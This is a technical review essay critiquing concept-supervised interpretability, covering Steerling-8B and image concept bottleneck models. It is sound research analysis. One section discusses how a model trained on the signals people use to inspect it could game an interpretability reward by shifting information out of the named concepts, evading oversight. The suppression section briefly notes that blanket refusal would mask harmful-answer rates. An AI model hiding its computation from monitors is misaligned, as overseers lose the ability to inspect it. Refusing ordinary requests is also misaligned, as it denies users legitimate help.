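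Corrections can expose the error. Suppose the task is instead to recognise baseball broadcasts, and f relies on the same misnamed feature to reach 100% accuracy. Setting "throwing" to its true value then gives the wrong answer on the 100 clips that show throwing or come from a baseball broadcast, but not both, and accuracy falls to 90%. The fall shows that something is wrong, but leakage or a combination of values that f hasn't learned to handle could also cause it.

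Copying the feature's value from another clip, as Huang and colleagues did with cities, is more informative than inserting a label. Suppose the model that flags shoulder strain is given a clip of a picnic with no throwing and no baseball, and the feature's value is replaced with its value from a baseball clip without a throw. The model will flag the picnic if the feature detects baseball, but not if it detects throwing. If the value comes from a snowball fight instead, the results are reversed. Only the feature changes, so the test also confirms that the output depends on it.

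A value copied from a clip with both baseball and throwing makes the model flag the picnic whether its feature tracks the concept or the topic, and a value copied from another quiet picnic changes nothing in either case. The informative source clips are again the 100 in which the concept or the topic appears without the other.

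## Language models trained with concept labels

Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, is the largest test of concept supervision so far. The company Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens of text labelled with the 33,732 Atlas concepts, most of which are topics. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs report, based on the company's own measurements, that models of this kind become easier to interpret as they get larger.

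Most language models write one token at a time. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in over many steps. During training, it learns to restore tokens that have been masked in a text. Its concept component also works in models that write one token at a time.

### Splitting each score into three parts

An ordinary language model turns its final hidden state h into a score for every possible next token y. The score is h·W_y, where W_y is a list of weights for that token. Steerling inserts a *concept module* just before this step, which rewrites the hidden state as a sum:

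h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

- k̂ comes from the *known* concepts, which have labels. A small network reads h and gives each known concept i an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned vector Kᵢ, and k̂ is the sum of all the products kᵢKᵢ.
- û has the same form but comes from 101,196 *unknown* concepts, which have no labels and which the model develops by itself.
- ε = h − k̂ − û is the *residual*, whatever the concepts fail to capture.

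The last step is linear, so the score ℓ_y splits exactly into three parts:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Each known concept adds kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) to the score of a token y, where kᵢ is the concept's activation, Kᵢ is its vector and W_y is the token's weights. For example, if "throwing" has an activation of 0.8 and the product of its vector and the weights for "pitcher" is 2.5, it adds 2 to the score of "pitcher". The finished model uses only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones for each token, so a user has at most 160 contributions to read.

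The exact sum is weaker evidence than it seems. Madsen and colleagues note that h̄ always equals h when the residual is included, because the residual is defined as the difference. Anyone could choose k̂ and û at random in a trained language model and get an equally exact sum by calling the rest ε. The split is informative only if the residual is small and the named concepts mean what their names suggest.

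The design originally had no residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) passed only k̂ + û to the last step, so every prediction had to go through concepts. When Madsen and colleagues later tested this on a smaller model, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for a model with the residual. They kept the residual, but randomly dropped parts of it during training to reduce the model's reliance on it.

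### How the labels train the concepts

A label applies to a whole passage, but the model computes an activation for every token. The concept loss bridges this gap with *OR-aggregation*:

k_chunk = 1 − Π(1 − k_t)

Here k_t is the concept's activation at masked token t, and Π is the product over all masked tokens in the passage. If the activations are independent probabilities, k_chunk is the probability that the concept occurs at least once. For example, activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss is the cross-entropy between k_chunk and the passage's label, averaged over all known concepts.

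A concept can satisfy a positive label by responding strongly to a single token or weakly to every token. An activation of only 0.05 on each of 100 masked tokens gives k_chunk = 0.994. A "throwing" concept could therefore fit its label by responding to the throw or by responding faintly to every word about the game.

The formula also treats every unlabelled concept as absent, so if the annotator overlooks a throw, the loss penalises a concept that correctly detects it.

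Two further losses train the unknown concepts. The *reconstruction loss* penalises the squared distance between û and h − k̂_GT, where k̂_GT is the known part computed from the labels instead of the model's own activations. This makes the unknown concepts represent everything in h that the labels leave out. The *independence loss* penalises covariance between k̂ and û, so that the unknown concepts don't repeat what the known ones represent.

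Neither loss measures whether a known concept fits its name. Covariance measures only linear relationships, so û could still contain the same information in a nonlinear form. The penalty might be counterproductive if a labelled concept is correlated with an unlabelled topic. Suppose "throwing" has labels and baseball doesn't. An unknown concept that detected baseball would covary with "throwing" and incur the penalty, which would push the representation of baseball elsewhere, possibly into "throwing" itself.

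### Teacher forcing

The language modelling loss pushes the known concepts to carry any information that helps predict words, which can cause leakage. Guide Labs countered this with *teacher forcing*, in which the label-based k̂_GT sometimes replaces the model's own k̂. Guide Labs made this replacement every time at the start of training and half the time later on. During *mid-training*, a final 150 billion tokens of adjustment, it gradually reduced the rate to zero, because a model in use has no labels.

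Madsen and colleagues tested how much this matters on a smaller model by comparing a run that kept teacher forcing at 50% with one that reduced it to zero early in training. The two resulting models did equally well at predicting text and on two benchmarks. But when a language model rated how well each concept's vector matched its name, on a scale from 1 to 5, the model trained with 50% teacher forcing reached about 3.7, while the other stalled near 2.6.

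Teacher forcing may also draw concepts towards topics. The labels cover whole passages, so every token in a passage presumably receives the same k̂_GT. The vector for "throwing" is then trained to help predict all the words in passages with a throw, including those about the game's score. If the model had only the label to predict from, the best vector would raise each word's logit by the natural logarithm of its lift, the factor by which the word is over-represented in labelled passages. In the earlier example of 1,000 passages with correct labels, "throw" has a lift of 2.0 and "inning" has 1.8. The vector would raise their logits by 0.69 and 0.59, so it would promote baseball vocabulary almost as strongly as the word for the action.

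A large concept library can reduce this effect. "Inning" is equally common in the baseball passages with and without a throw, so a separate "baseball" concept could account for that word and leave "throwing" to account for "throw". But this requires enough passages with labels that distinguish throwing from baseball.

### The published measurements

Madsen and colleagues report four measures of interpretability after each stage of training. The last column is for the version trained to follow instructions.

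| Measure | Pretrained | Mid-trained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (1 is best) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (5 is best) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Concept loss (0 is best) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (0 is best) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

#### Concept contribution

This measures how much of a token's score comes from concepts instead of the residual:

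(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B*, gave a similar figure of over 84% as evidence that the model uses its concepts. But the formula counts unknown concepts as well as known ones. The table shows three hypothetical ways of scoring the word "pitcher".

| | First case | Second case | Third case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 3 | 0 | 10 |
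| Unknown concepts | 4 | 7 | −10 |
| Residual | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total score | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Concept contribution | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.952 |

The first two cases have almost exactly Steerling's value, although the named concepts contribute nothing in the second. In the third case, the known and unknown parts cancel, so the whole score equals the residual, yet the measure is at its highest because it ignores signs. The independence loss should make such cancellation less common but can't rule it out for individual words.

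Madsen and colleagues do not report the share due to known concepts alone, which would be more useful. Guide Labs has published a notebook that splits each token's score into known, unknown and residual parts, so outsiders could measure this share.

In one of the company's own tests, the unknown concepts seemed to affect the figure considerably. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues compressed the matrix of unknown concept vectors in a smaller model. Concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, but the known concepts matched their names as well as before. Guide Labs calls the unknown part "residual features" in its software documentation, which seems accurate because the reconstruction loss trains it to capture whatever the labels miss. Counting this part as interpretable requires separate evidence that people can understand the unknown concepts.

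#### Known concept alignment

The teacher-forcing test uses a rating from 1 to 5 for how well a concept's top tokens represent it. These are the tokens the concept promotes most, found by multiplying its vector by the weights for every token. Mistral-Small-3.1, the language model that also tagged the passages and named the concepts, gives the rating. A 3 means that some top tokens are relevant but many are off-topic, and a 4 means that most are relevant, so Steerling's 3.77 is reasonably good by this standard.

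However, a feature that only tracks a topic could easily pass this test. Under the judge's instructions, "semantically related terms all count", such as "Penguin", "ISBN" and "paperback" for a concept called "academic publishers". By that rule, "pitcher", "inning" and "bat" would probably count in favour of "throwing".

Alignment also covers only the words a concept promotes, which the vector Kᵢ determines. A separate network determines when the concept is active. A concept could promote "throw" and "hurl" but become active whenever the text is about baseball. Its rating would still be excellent, because the judge isn't given the passages that activate it.

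The result is still nontrivial, because no part of the pretraining loss directly links a concept's vector to words that express its name. The match must therefore come from learning the labels and the text together. Mid-training added a direct link through the steering exercises described below, but alignment was already 3.73 by then.

#### Concept loss

A loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model can identify concepts, because nearly all of the labels in the average are easy to predict. Each passage has labels for a handful of concepts, and the other 33,700 or so count as absent, so a model could score well by predicting a very low probability for every concept.

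Madsen and colleagues do not compare the loss with such a guess, but their figures are enough for a rough calculation. Their annotator assigned 4.93 million labels to 597,000 held-out passages, or about 8.3 per passage. The average concept therefore has a probability of p = 8.3 / 33,732 ≈ 0.000245. A model that ignored the passage and always predicted p for every concept would have an expected loss of

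−p·ln(p) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.0023

The published loss of 0.002 is rounded, so the true loss could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.0025, and the constant guess's score falls within that range. A slightly better guess would use each concept's frequency. If a tenth of the concepts accounted for 90% of the labels, that guess would score about 0.0019 without using any information from the passage. The result depends on the number of labels, though. The original tags gave only 4.2 concepts per passage, and at that rate the constant guess would score 0.0012.

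By comparison, a detector would have a loss of about 0.0003 if it gave a probability of 50% to all eight of a passage's concepts and to eight wrong ones, and nearly zero to the rest. Steerling's task is harder because part of each passage is masked, sometimes most of it. Steerling may also rank the right concepts far above the others while giving them low probabilities. But the published loss doesn't show that it detects concepts better than a model that never reads the passage. A measure of ranking, or the loss of the constant guess on the same passages, would make this much clearer.

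### Improvement with scale

Madsen and colleagues trained a series of smaller models to see how the four measures change with compute. Some were diffusion models and others predicted one token at a time. All four measures improved with more compute in both kinds of model. Among the diffusion models, a tenfold increase in compute raised concept contribution by about 0.07 and alignment by about 0.45 points, and lowered the concept loss by less than 0.0005.

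The researchers then used the smaller models to predict the results for Steerling, which took about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. They first based their predictions on compute alone and got a contribution of 0.915 and an alignment of 3.87, both slightly above the actual values. The independence loss was 1.55, better than the predicted 2.16. But it was worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second method, which used model size and the amount of training text as separate variables and fitted the small models better.

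More training text mainly improved alignment, and larger models mainly improved the concept and independence losses. These trends don't show that the models learned concepts rather than topics, because the measures can't distinguish the two. A larger model might just learn more thoroughly which words accompany each label, and its alignment would then rise even if the labels followed topics.

Ismail and colleagues had earlier found that concept detection, measured by AUC, stayed flat as models grew. This doesn't necessarily contradict the later paper, because the design had changed and AUC depends only on how well a model ranks passages, so a model's probabilities can improve without raising it. Ismail and colleagues also found that probes detected the labelled concepts better from the concept representations than from the residual ones, and that this advantage persisted in larger models.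 This supports the idea that the module gathers label-related information in the intended place.

Training with concept labels seems to reduce ordinary performance moderately. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Meta's Llama 2 7B and 60.0% for Llama 3 8B, both of which took more compute to train.

### Steering

To steer Steerling towards a concept, the researchers add the concept's vector to the hidden state at every masked position, in a chosen layer and every later one. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this with 100 concepts and 20 prompts per concept. A Mistral model gave each text two separate scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for the quality of the writing. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371.

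Madsen and colleagues later added an important comparison in which they put the concept's name and description in the prompt. They used one fixed prompt and 72 random concepts. The harmonic mean in the last column is low if either score is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
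| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed concepts more strongly than prompting did, but the writing was much worse. In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model had not learned to respond to an added concept vector because it had never encountered one during training.

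They therefore added four short steering exercises to mid-training, using about 400 million tokens of text with labels for individual tokens. The exercises inserted a concept's vector where the concept occurred and trained the model with two losses. One, −log k_t, rewarded the module for activating the inserted concept. The other rewarded the model for raising the probability of the words with the highest lift for that concept.

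The second loss could strengthen a link with the topic, because training "throwing" to produce high-lift words such as "inning" would make it better at writing about baseball. The exercises had a modest effect, raising the concept score from 1.208 to 1.244 and the quality score from 0.989 to 1.139 in a shorter comparison with and without them.

None of these scores measures whether steering also changed other concepts. If steering towards "throwing" produced a report of a baseball game, the report would probably contain throws and score highly. Huang and colleagues' test with cities would penalise a change to a city's continent that also changed its time zone, but the steering benchmark has no equivalent penalty. In the baseball example, a judge could also rate how often the steered text mentioned baseball.

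Steering also doesn't test the exact formula for a concept's contribution. The formula predicts the effect of changing an activation at the last step. A vector added in earlier layers passes through attention and other nonlinear operations, so its effect on the output can be quite different.

### Suppression

One way to remove a concept is to subtract its contribution from every token's score. This lowers the scores of tokens the concept promotes, but it also raises the scores of tokens the concept suppresses. When Madsen and colleagues did this for academic and commercial publishing, the model started to favour unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They now subtract the contribution only from tokens the concept promotes, and also push the hidden state away from the concept in earlier layers.

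The main evidence that suppression works is a set of examples. Nguyen gave the model a prompt about a landlord who refuses to return a deposit, and tried to make it stop mentioning tenancy law. But suppressing the words associated with a concept is easier than suppressing the concept itself. A model might stop writing "landlord" and "lease" and still use what it has inferred about the dispute.

*Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports the only large effect. On prompts about weapons, self-harm and similar subjects, a combination of methods reduced the share of harmful answers from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs got a smaller improvement by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 corrective examples.

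One method suppressed concepts that were active during harmful answers. The other recorded the concept activations that produced the reply "I cannot help with that" and imposed them on a new prompt. The second method can work even if every concept has the wrong name, because it copies the whole pattern that leads to a refusal. The reported figure combines both methods, so it doesn't show how much the named concepts contributed. A model that refused everything would also give no harmful answers, so judging the result also requires the refusal rate on harmless prompts.

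### Concepts the model found by itself

Steerling's unknown concepts are a useful comparison because they come from the same model but had no labels. For *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs looked at the tokens each unknown concept promotes and named the concepts whose tokens had a recognisable theme. These included concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages, and for broken Unicode characters.

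The company then compared about 33,000 known concepts with about 100,000 unknown ones. A coherence score computed from the model's representations was mostly between 0.35 and 0.45 for the known concepts and between 0.20 and 0.30 for the unknown ones, though the two distributions overlapped substantially. A language model also rated each concept from 0 to 10 on crispness and usefulness, based on its name and top tokens. Both groups scored about 7 to 8 on crispness and 5 to 7 on usefulness.

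Guide Labs sees it as good news that the unknown concepts, which were learned without labels, also have tidy lists of tokens. But this weakens the case that such lists demonstrate the value of the labels. The comparison slightly favours the unknown concepts, because their names were chosen to fit their tokens, while the known concepts were named before the model existed. A good match is therefore more impressive for a known concept, since its tokens could have failed to fit its name.

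Labels do have a practical advantage that these ratings don't measure. A user who wants to monitor or suppress a particular concept can find it by name instead of searching through 100,000 vectors. Finding a concept by name doesn't show that it behaves as the name suggests.

### Can a model be trained to look interpretable?

A forum post titled *Steerling-8B*, like the company's announcement, objects to the whole approach. It calls the concept loss an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. According to the post, such training could produce the right signals without the computation they are supposed to reveal, so Steerling might appear interpretable while its named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

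The objection does not hold at the last step of the computation. Raising a known concept's activation by δ while keeping the other two parts fixed changes the score of token y by exactly δ(Kᵢ·W_y). The residual has to stay fixed because recomputing it would cancel the edit. The known concepts lie on the path to the answer, unlike the output of an auxiliary concept loss, and each one's direct contribution can be calculated exactly. In Madsen and colleagues' terms, this gives causal faithfulness for edits at that step, as long as the edits stay within the range that occurred in training.

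That guarantee is narrow, because any model with a linear last step has the same property for any vector, named or not. It also doesn't cover how the model computed h. The 32 layers before the concept module exchange information through ordinary hidden states, so the model may compute an answer there and activate the related concepts afterwards. For example, a list with "baseball" and "sports results" at the top might correctly explain why the word "Yankees" scored highly at the last step, without showing how the model determined who won. A concept's effect can also be real but tiny, which is why the share due to the known concepts matters.

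Semantic faithfulness, or whether concepts match their names, remains an open question, because the additive path gives a concept's exact influence even when the concept is misnamed. Without teacher forcing, alignment fell from 3.7 to 2.6, which shows that the language modelling loss can pull concepts away from their names. Guide Labs noticed the drop because it measured alignment as well as performance, but the alignment rating might not fall if a concept drifted towards a related topic.

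The comparison with the forbidden technique seems too pessimistic in one respect. The concern there is that penalising a model for suspicious signals will train it to hide them and keep the behaviour. Steerling's concept loss doesn't reward the model for appearing harmless. It trains for the same activation whether a passage gives good or bad advice, which creates little pressure to conceal anything in particular. The features are more likely to fail by faithfully reproducing flawed labels. That would change if developers used the concepts in later training. Madsen and colleagues, for example, propose rewarding a model for which concepts it uses to decide. A model could then earn the reward by moving information from the known concepts to the unknown ones or the residual.

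### A smaller set of concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) applied concept supervision to language models on a much smaller scale. It used ChatGPT to define concepts for particular datasets, including the sentiment datasets SST2 and Yelp Polarity, and AG News, whose articles are categorized as world, sport, business or technology news. Madsen and colleagues consider such concept labels high-quality but far too narrow for training a general model.

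Using a narrow set of concepts makes it somewhat easier to tell whether features track concepts or only topics. The news categories are themselves topics, so the problem arises mainly with sentiment, where a feature named "positive" could learn that certain foods or film genres tend to get good reviews. With only a few concepts, researchers can check the labels by hand and collect counterexamples for each concept, such as bad reviews of popular foods. This would be much harder for Steerling, which has 33,732 known concepts, because writing just ten counterfactual pairs for each would mean writing more than 337,000.

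## Image models supervised through vision-language models

Concept labels for images can take less compute to produce than Steerling's passage tags, because the language model doesn't have to process every example. In the label-free design of Oikarinen and colleagues, the language model only lists phrases for each class, and CLIP labels the images.

### Labels from similarity scores

CLIP's score for a picture x and a phrase t is the product of the vectors it computes for them, E_I(x) and E_T(t):

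P(x,t) = E_I(x)·E_T(t)

For vectors of the same length, the score is higher when their directions are closer. Oikarinen and colleagues took a trained network, called the backbone, and added a layer with one feature per phrase. They trained each feature to follow its phrase's scores, using a loss that compares the cubes of the standardised values, so the pictures with the highest scores matter most. A final classifier uses 25 to 35 of these features per class. The ImageNet version had 4,505 concepts and classified 72.0% of pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% for the original network.

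These scores can reflect the class instead of the concept because the phrases come from class names. In the leakage study by Sun and colleagues, the labels depended on the class by design. GPT-4 listed the visible parts of each class and their typical shapes, colours and sizes. Each training picture could receive only phrases written for its true class, and CLIP's scores determined which of those applied. If GPT-4 wrote "pointed beak" for only one species, no picture of another species could get that label, even if it showed a pointed beak. Sun and colleagues used this restriction to keep irrelevant concepts out of the model, but it also means that a feature could match many labels just by detecting the class.

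Another difficulty is that the score covers the whole picture. Suppose CLIP's directions for throws, baseball and snow are orthogonal unit vectors t, b and s. Captions about throwing are often about baseball, so let the vector for the word "throwing" be 0.8·t + 0.6·b. The setting fills most of the frame, so let it count twice as much as the action in a picture's vector.

| Photograph | Image vector | Score for "throwing" |
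|---|---|---|
| Baseball, with a throw | (t + 2b)/√5 | 0.89 |
| Baseball, no throw | b | 0.60 |
| Snowball fight, with a throw | (t + 2s)/√5 | 0.36 |

The baseball picture without a throw scores much higher for "throwing" than the snowball fight does, and a feature trained on these scores would learn the same ranking.

Real scores seem to depend heavily on the surroundings. Saralajew and colleagues cite a finding that deleting the region that shows a concept leaves label-free concept scores at 87% to 90% of their original value. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) names two main concerns in research on CLIP: reliance on spurious features, and "concept hallucination", in which CLIP detects concepts that aren't there. It adds that the concepts in a bottleneck are often highly correlated by design. Oikarinen and colleagues found such errors in their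 own model. Its "a hat" feature was strongly active on a picture of a strainer, which the model labeled "poke bonnet". Setting the feature to zero corrected the answer.

### Random words as a control

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a bottleneck's accuracy depends on its concepts by replacing them with nonsense. Using bird classifiers that relied only on CLIP's scores, they compared attributes written by GPT-3 with random phrases of one to five English words. With 512 phrases, the random ones did just as well. With 256 they did nearly as well, but with 64 their accuracy dropped sharply.

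Yan and colleagues also tried phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings". These phrases lost more information than random words when there were many of them, because their vectors are so similar, but did better when there were few. The meaning of the phrases therefore mattered only when the classifier had too few scores to recover the picture's whole 512-number vector.

Yan and colleagues' comparison with human labels supports the same conclusion. A classifier that used people's yes-or-no labels for 312 bird attributes identified 47% of the birds, while one that used CLIP's scores for the same attributes identified 53%. With only eight attributes, they identified 4% and 13%. Yan's team explains the difference by noise in the human labels, which probably contributes. But CLIP's scores are continuous, so they can also carry information about the species beyond the listed attributes.

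In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used nonsense strings such as "yeoxs" as concepts in one test and terms from Roman law in another. The models in both tests classified more than 85% of the pictures correctly on ImageNet100, a smaller version of ImageNet.

### Why the names can drop out

The explanation is simple linear algebra. In the label-free design, a matrix W_c turns the backbone's representation z into concept scores, and a second matrix W_F turns those scores into class scores:

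class scores = W_F·(W_c·z) = (W_F·W_c)·z

The two matrices multiply into one, so the model has the same form as a classifier with no concepts at all. For example, suppose z contains only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and two meaningless "concepts" compute

s₁ = z₁ + 2z₂ and s₂ = 3z₁ − z₂

The original numbers are then z₁ = (s₁ + 2s₂)/7 and z₂ = (3s₁ − s₂)/7. A final layer can therefore compute any weighted sum of z₁ and z₂ from the two scores, whatever the scores are named.

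Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version. Take any linear classifier with weights w on a representation of d numbers, and replace the representation with k random weighted sums of those numbers. The best classifier on the random sums has an expected squared error of at most

λ_max·(1 − k/d)·‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

where λ_max is the largest variance of the representation in any direction and ‖w‖² is the squared length of w. The factor 1 − k/d appears because k random directions capture, on average, a share k/d of the squared length of w. With as many concepts as numbers in the representation, nothing is lost. The theorem helps to explain why Schmalwasser and colleagues' random projections worked so well.

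When a bottleneck adds linear layers to a trained backbone and has plenty of concepts, its accuracy mainly measures the information the backbone already had, whatever the features are called. Tests by Oikarinen and colleagues are consistent with this. Their filters remove unsuitable concepts, such as ones CLIP rarely detects in the data, but turning off all the filters changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 86.3% to 86.6%.

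Tapli and colleagues propose computing the concept scores with a small nonlinear network, so that the two stages no longer multiply into one matrix. They say this makes accuracy reflect how relevant the concepts are. But the scores can still carry extra information, because the network learns to imitate CLIP's scores, and Yan and colleagues' classifiers could identify birds from CLIP's scores for random words.

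They also suggest testing a set of concepts before training. The test converts a picture's concept scores into shares pᵢ that add up to 1, then computes their entropy, −Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ. The entropy is 0 if one concept has the whole share, and about 4.6 if 100 concepts share equally. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out, which should rarely happen with irrelevant words. In one version, the researchers first average the scores over all pictures of a class. A "throwing" score that tracks baseball would probably pass that version, since it would stand out on baseball pictures and stay low on others.

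### Limiting the number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues' theorem assumes that the final layer can use every concept. A layer that can use only a few is much less able to undo a random mixture. They therefore compare models, including their own VLG-CBM, at the same *number of effective concepts* (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class in the final layer. The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5, few enough for a person to read every concept behind a decision.

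| Dataset and backbone | Random features | Label-free design | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds, network trained on birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

With CLIP as the backbone, random features fall well behind the named ones, so the limit distinguishes the two. In the last row, however, random features beat the label-free design by 15 points and come within 7 points of VLG-CBM. That backbone had already learned to tell the bird species apart, so even random mixtures of its activations probably separate many of them, and the final layer can choose the best few of 512 mixtures for each species.

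A low NEC also favours features that detect the class. If a feature named "red crest" responded to every cardinal and to no other bird, a model could recognise cardinals with that one concept, even in pictures where the crest is hidden. High accuracy with five concepts per class shows that each feature is highly informative about the class, which rules out most random mixtures but not features that only correlate with the topic.

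The NEC limit does make explanations more complete. Many interfaces list only the five most important concepts. To test whether those five are enough, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class in a label-free bird classifier trained without the limit, and 49% of its decisions changed.

### Tying labels to regions

VLG-CBM also changes the labels. For each training picture, Srivastava and colleagues gave the object detector Grounding DINO the list of concepts for the picture's class. They counted a concept as present if the detector drew a box for it with a confidence above 0.15. They removed concepts that never got a box, which should include sounds and other invisible properties. They also cropped some pictures to a single box and used only that box's concept as the label.

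Measured against the bird annotations, these labels had 72% precision and 97% recall. Debole and colleagues measured a much higher precision for the same detector, perhaps because they used different settings or reference labels.

Requiring a box is better than scoring the whole picture, because the detector has to find something to label. But the class still affects the labels, since the detector looks only for phrases written for the picture's true class. If a crow's list includes "black wings" but another black-winged bird's list doesn't, the feature would be trained on pictures of the second bird as examples without black wings.

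Training uses the boxes only to crop pictures. The concept layer receives a representation of the whole picture and a list of yes-or-no labels, so it can still learn to predict "black wings" from the head or the background. Cropping should discourage this by showing the concept without most of its surroundings. Srivastava and colleagues measured only how cropping affected task accuracy, which hardly changed unless they cropped every picture. They didn't test whether cropping made the features respond to the right region.

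People who compared the top five concepts from VLG-CBM with those from the label-free design had a consistent but modest preference for VLG-CBM, giving it an average of 3.33 on a scale where 3 means no preference and 5 a strong preference for it. On Waterbirds, a dataset that places the birds on new backgrounds, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 69.8% for VLG-CBM and from 76.7% to 69.8% for the ordinary network. Srivastava and colleagues present this as evidence that their model generalises as well as the ordinary network. It also suggests that labels from boxes did little to reduce the influence of the background, which is unsurprising because the concept layer sits on top of the same backbone.

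#### Scoring objects separately

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) uses image regions both during training and when making predictions. A detector finds objects in the picture, and a CLIP-based method scores the concepts in the whole picture and in a crop of each object. The model then combines the scores, for example by adding them or taking the highest. In one example, scoring the crops revealed a fork and a wine glass that were not detected from the whole picture.

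The largest gain was on COCOLogic, a new set of tasks defined by logical combinations of objects, such as "pair of pets". Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 68.8% with a detector trained on the same collection of photographs, and to 62.4% with a general-purpose detector. The ordinary bottleneck reached only 60.0% when allowed as many active concepts as the object-based model, so the gain came mainly from the crops. On SUN397, whose classes are scenes, accuracy improved by at most half a percentage point.

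These are again task accuracies, and according to the paper, its approach does not fix poorly aligned concepts or shortcut learning. The total still includes the scores for the whole picture, so a high "throwing" score from a baseball field would still count. Crops of small objects also sometimes produced noisy concepts. However, crops make it easier to check concepts that are objects. If the model keeps the scores for each crop separate, a user can see which object supposedly contains the concept.

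#### Concepts in small patches

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, compute concepts for every small patch of the picture. They first smooth CLIP's patch representations so that patches with similar content have similar values. They then train a sparse autoencoder, the type of network whose features Mueller and colleagues steered, on these representations without concept labels. The features are named only after training, each from the text whose CLIP vector is closest to the feature's direction, with some adjustments for specialised concepts.

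Comparing patches instead of whole pictures helps to separate concepts that merely appear in the same pictures. Wittenmayer and colleagues treat one concept as a broader "parent" of another if it is nearly always active when the other is. If most photographs of cows also show a field, comparing whole pictures could make "field" a parent of "cow". Comparing patches should remove this false relationship, because the cow and the field mostly occupy different patches. On a measure of how consistently each concept picks out similar image regions, CFM scored 0.465, while two earlier methods scored just under 0.30.

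This is the most thorough of the three remedies, but a local feature can still depend on its surroundings. CLIP's encoder exchanges information between patches before the concepts are computed, so the patch that shows a player's arm may already contain information about the stadium. Even strict locality is not enough if the labels follow the class. When Saralajew and colleagues computed each bird concept from a single small region, the features for the body, wings and tail relied on the head instead. The features' names have a similar weakness, because the closest phrase in CLIP's text space may describe the topic a feature usually appears with.

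*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports that learning prototypes, or typical local examples, of each concept greatly improves localisation, but acknowledges that the method inherits CLIP's biases. All of these remedies use a pretrained model to determine what a phrase looks like, so a concept can be localised to a smaller region and still reflect that model's mistakes.

### Comparing supervised features with unsupervised ones

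Sparse autoencoders offer another check on concept supervision. If a network really represents a concept, a method that never sees the label might find it too. A supervised bottleneck and a sparse autoencoder each produce a set of directions in the network's representation. The set's *concept cone* contains every weighted sum of those directions with no negative weights. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) tested how much of the bottleneck's cone the autoencoder recovers.

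They used several measures:

- *Coverage* is the share of the supervised directions' squared length that sparse, non-negative sums of autoencoder directions can rebuild.
- *R²* is the share of the variation in the supervised concept scores that a linear formula can predict from all the autoencoder's features together.
- *F1* compares the 20 most active features of each kind on the same picture, after matching every autoencoder feature to the supervised concept it correlates with most.
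- *Alignment* averages how closely single features match, both in direction and in when they are active.

The table shows results for the same type of network, ResNet-50, on two datasets. The random autoencoder is untrained.

| Measure (1 is best) | Birds, trained | Birds, random | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| R² | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
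| F1 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Alignment | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The random autoencoder has much higher coverage than the trained one, probably because random directions spread out more evenly, so sums of them can approximate almost any vector. The random autoencoder's R² of 0.85 on the birds is, like the result for the random words, a case of random mixtures preserving information. Training helps on the other three measures, and Rocchi and colleagues conclude that no single measure is sufficient.

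The low F1 and alignment scores are more informative about the concepts. Together, the autoencoder's features contain most of the information in the supervised scores, but a single feature rarely matches a single concept. The supervised concepts may be blends of what the network represents, or the autoencoder may have split them differently.

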